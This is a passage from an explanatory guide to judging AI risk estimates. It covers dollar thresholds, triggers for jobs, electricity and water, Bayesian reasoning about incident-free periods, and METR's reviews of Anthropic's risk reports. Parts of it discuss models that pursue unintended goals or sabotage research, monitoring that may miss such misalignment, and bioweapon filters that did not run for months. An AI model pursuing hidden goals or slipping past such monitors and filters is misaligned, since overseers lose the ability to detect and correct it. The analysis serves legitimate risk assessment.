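According to Stelling and colleagues, several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. If a rule allows each new model to add 10% to the risk from existing models, ten releases could raise the total risk to 2.6 times its original level without anyone breaking the rule.

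Economic disruption mostly falls outside these frameworks. OpenAI's criteria exclude most job displacement. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 concentrates on misaligned models, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company's risk threshold might cover only direct harms, and give worker displacement as an example of a harm this would exclude. The Berkeley report is an exception because it includes a threshold for socioeconomic disruption, but that threshold doesn't specify a number of jobs.

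### How a dollar threshold can mislead

Some companies treat $100 billion of damage as the level at which a risk warrants extra safeguards. Cybercrime could easily reach that level. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reviews 27 earlier estimates and puts the yearly cost at about $500 billion. Individuals lose $200 billion, businesses lose or spend another $200 billion dealing with attacks, and extra spending on defence accounts for the remaining $100 billion.

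A 20% increase would therefore add $100 billion. Criminals could cause this just by using AI to carry out their existing crimes more efficiently. But the 90% interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the increase in cybercrime needed to add $100 billion ranges from 10% to 100%.

Nobody could measure such an increase directly, because many victims don't report their losses and definitions of cybercrime keep changing. The trend without AI is also uncertain. If cybercrime costs would have grown by 10% a year without AI, they would have passed the 20% threshold in two years anyway. And since the total includes spending on defence, companies that buy better protection could push it over the threshold even while crime falls.

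For attacks on the power grid, a threshold of $100 billion in damage is too high. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that this much damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid. The main obstacle is coordinating attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, so there is no single technical skill for a developer to test.

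An AI system that let unskilled people do all this would probably already be more dangerous in other ways, so a developer that waited for this ability would act too late. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation holds them back. GovAI suggests that $10 billion attacks, which seem considerably easier, may be a more useful threshold.

A company that applied the $100 billion threshold to both risks would have to respond to a modest rise in fraud but could ignore a $50 billion blackout. Companies therefore need one limit for total yearly losses and another for losses from a single event. They also need warning signs that appear before the losses do. For cybercrime, GovAI proposes tracking AI-generated code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in the number of people who work in fraud operations.

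### Triggers for jobs, electricity and water

The best trigger for government action depends on whether acting after the harm begins can still help. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on what AI can do and adjusting workforce policy as the labour market changes.

The triggers for the imaginary country might look like this.

| Indicator | Trigger | Action | Possible false alarm |
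|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring of workers under 26 in exposed jobs | 5 points below hiring in other jobs, averaged over three months | Expand apprenticeships and help with job searches | Higher interest rates hit office work |
| Workers displaced from exposed jobs | More than 400,000 in a quarter | Pay for more retraining places | A recession |
| Labour share of national income | Down 2 points over two years | Review taxes on wages and profits | Profits rise temporarily in a boom |
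| Local electricity | Spare capacity at peak times below 10% | Delay new data centres until they bring their own supply | One unusually hot summer |
| Local water | Data centres use 5% of a river basin's dry-season supply | Require recycled water or air cooling | One unusually dry year |

*Invented triggers, for illustration.*

The moderate scenario in the labour entry has 3.6 million displaced workers over five years, or 180,000 a quarter. A quarterly figure above 400,000 would suggest that displacement is much faster than the ministry planned for. The labour share changes too slowly to serve as an emergency warning, but it can show a shift from wages to profits that does not appear in unemployment figures.

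Triggers for electricity and water should be local because a national average can look fine while one town runs short. Since building power lines takes years, the grid operator should also count data centres that have signed contracts for power but haven't opened yet.

Every trigger needs an owner, a budget and a rule for ending the action. If the ministry has to ask parliament for money after hiring falls, the trigger saves little time. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They suggest revising assumptions about slow progress if, for example, AI can complete weeks-long software projects without human help. Such a result need not release retraining money by itself, but it should raise the probability the ministry assigns to its rapid scenario.

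### False alarms and late help

A lower trigger catches real problems sooner but also goes off more often by chance. Suppose nothing has changed in the labour market, but the monthly gap in hiring between exposed and other jobs varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. (The figures in this example are invented.) If the gap follows a normal distribution, hiring in exposed jobs will fall at least 5 points behind in 4.8% of months. A ministry that acts whenever a single month shows a gap that large therefore has a 44% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

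Using quarterly averages reduces the standard deviation to 1.7 points (3/√3) and the yearly chance of a false alarm to under 1%. It also raises the chance of detecting a true gap of 8 points to 96%, from 84% with a single month. However, the ministry may have to wait up to three months longer to act.

How certain the ministry should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose an unnecessary retraining scheme wastes $200 million, while starting a necessary one a year late costs workers $1.8 billion in earnings. If p is the probability that the problem is real, the ministry breaks even when:

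p × $1.8 billion = (1 − p) × $200 million

This gives p = 10%, so the ministry should start the scheme once it puts the probability above 10%. Waiting until it is 95% sure would be an expensive mistake.

Acting in stages reduces the cost of false alarms. The ministry could recruit instructors and design courses when a low threshold is crossed, then pay for thousands of places when a higher one is. This is particularly useful if displacement happens quickly, because in Levy Yeyati's model each additional displaced worker makes others wait longer for retraining.

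### How much a quiet period shows

Estimates should change as evidence arrives, but estimates of rare events change slowly. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of a catastrophe is either 1% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely. After five years without a catastrophe, the probability that the higher rate is correct is:

(0.5 × 0.9⁵) / (0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.99⁵) = 38%

Her overall estimate of the yearly chance falls only from 5.5% to 4.4%. After 20 quiet years, she should still give the higher rate a 13% chance of being correct. A catastrophe in the first year would have raised that chance to 91%.

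For rarer events, a few quiet years provide almost no evidence about the rate. Starting from even odds between annual rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, five quiet years lower the probability of the higher rate only to 49.9%, and lowering it to 38% would take about 530 quiet years. These calculations also assume that the rate stays constant. AI systems improve within months, so a quiet 2026 is weak evidence about 2029.

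Even a short period without incidents can be evidence against frequent problems. When the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. A model with a 30% chance of causing a major incident each week would have only a 12% chance of going six weeks without one, while a model with a 1% chance per year would almost certainly do so.

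Near misses can speed up learning, and Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on them. Suppose there are 20 failed attacks for every successful one. A 1% yearly chance of a successful attack then implies about one failed attack in five years, while a 10% chance implies about ten. If investigators find three failed attacks in that time and no successful ones, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. But this assumes they find nearly all the failed attacks. If they find only 30%, they would discover about three on average under the higher rate.

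Monthly labour data can answer some questions much faster. Suppose the ministry thinks hiring in exposed jobs is equally likely to be unchanged or to have fallen 5 points behind, and the monthly figures have the same random variation as before. If the gap averages 5 points over three months, the probability of a real fall rises from 50% to over 98%.

If AI and higher interest rates would both produce a 5-point fall, the ministry can't identify the cause by collecting more months of data. It needs comparisons like the Danish one between firms that use AI and firms that don't.

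### What an outside reviewer can confirm

For catastrophic risks, outside reviewers can partly make up for the lack of events by checking the reasoning behind an estimate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" in February to "low" in August 2026.

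Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with eight main claims. These include that its models probably don't have strong hidden capabilities, that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A reader who takes the two quoted phrases to mean 1% and 70% would estimate a 0.3% chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail, while one who takes them to mean 10% and 50% would estimate 5%.

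Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the rating on behalf of METR that October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that weren't in the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

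The reason for a low risk rating affects how long the rating remains valid. If a model is safe because its training gave it good goals, a more capable successor with similar training might be safe too. If it is safe because it can't do enough damage to warrant a higher rating, the rating should expire as soon as a more capable model is ready.

Reviewers can also find mistakes in the evidence. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

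Even with more access, a reviewer can be unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, though such thresholds are supposed to be easier to check than risk. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

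The public can check even less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

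Safeguards can fail without the analyst knowing. According to The Next Web, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping people build biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for about 11 months, until April 2026. Suppose an analyst assumes that filters block 95% of dangerous requests, but 10% of those requests bypass the filters. Then 14.5% get through, nearly three times the assumed 5%. The contractors may have been much less likely than the public to misuse the models, so the increase in risk could have been small. But the analyst should have a record showing that the filters were running, as well as a test showing that they work.

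### A checklist for judging an estimate

1. What harm does the estimate cover, who would suffer it, and over what period?
2. How much of that harm would happen without AI?
3. Is the figure a central estimate, an average or an upper limit, and how wide is the range?
4. Does it come from records, a tested model or personal judgment, and how accurate were the same people's earlier forecasts on similar questions?
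5. Which assumption would change the answer most?
6. Who benefits from a high or low figure, and what evidence could outside reviewers see?
7. What level would change the decision, and did anyone write it down beforehand?
8. What could happen in the next year that would show the estimate is wrong, and when does it expire?
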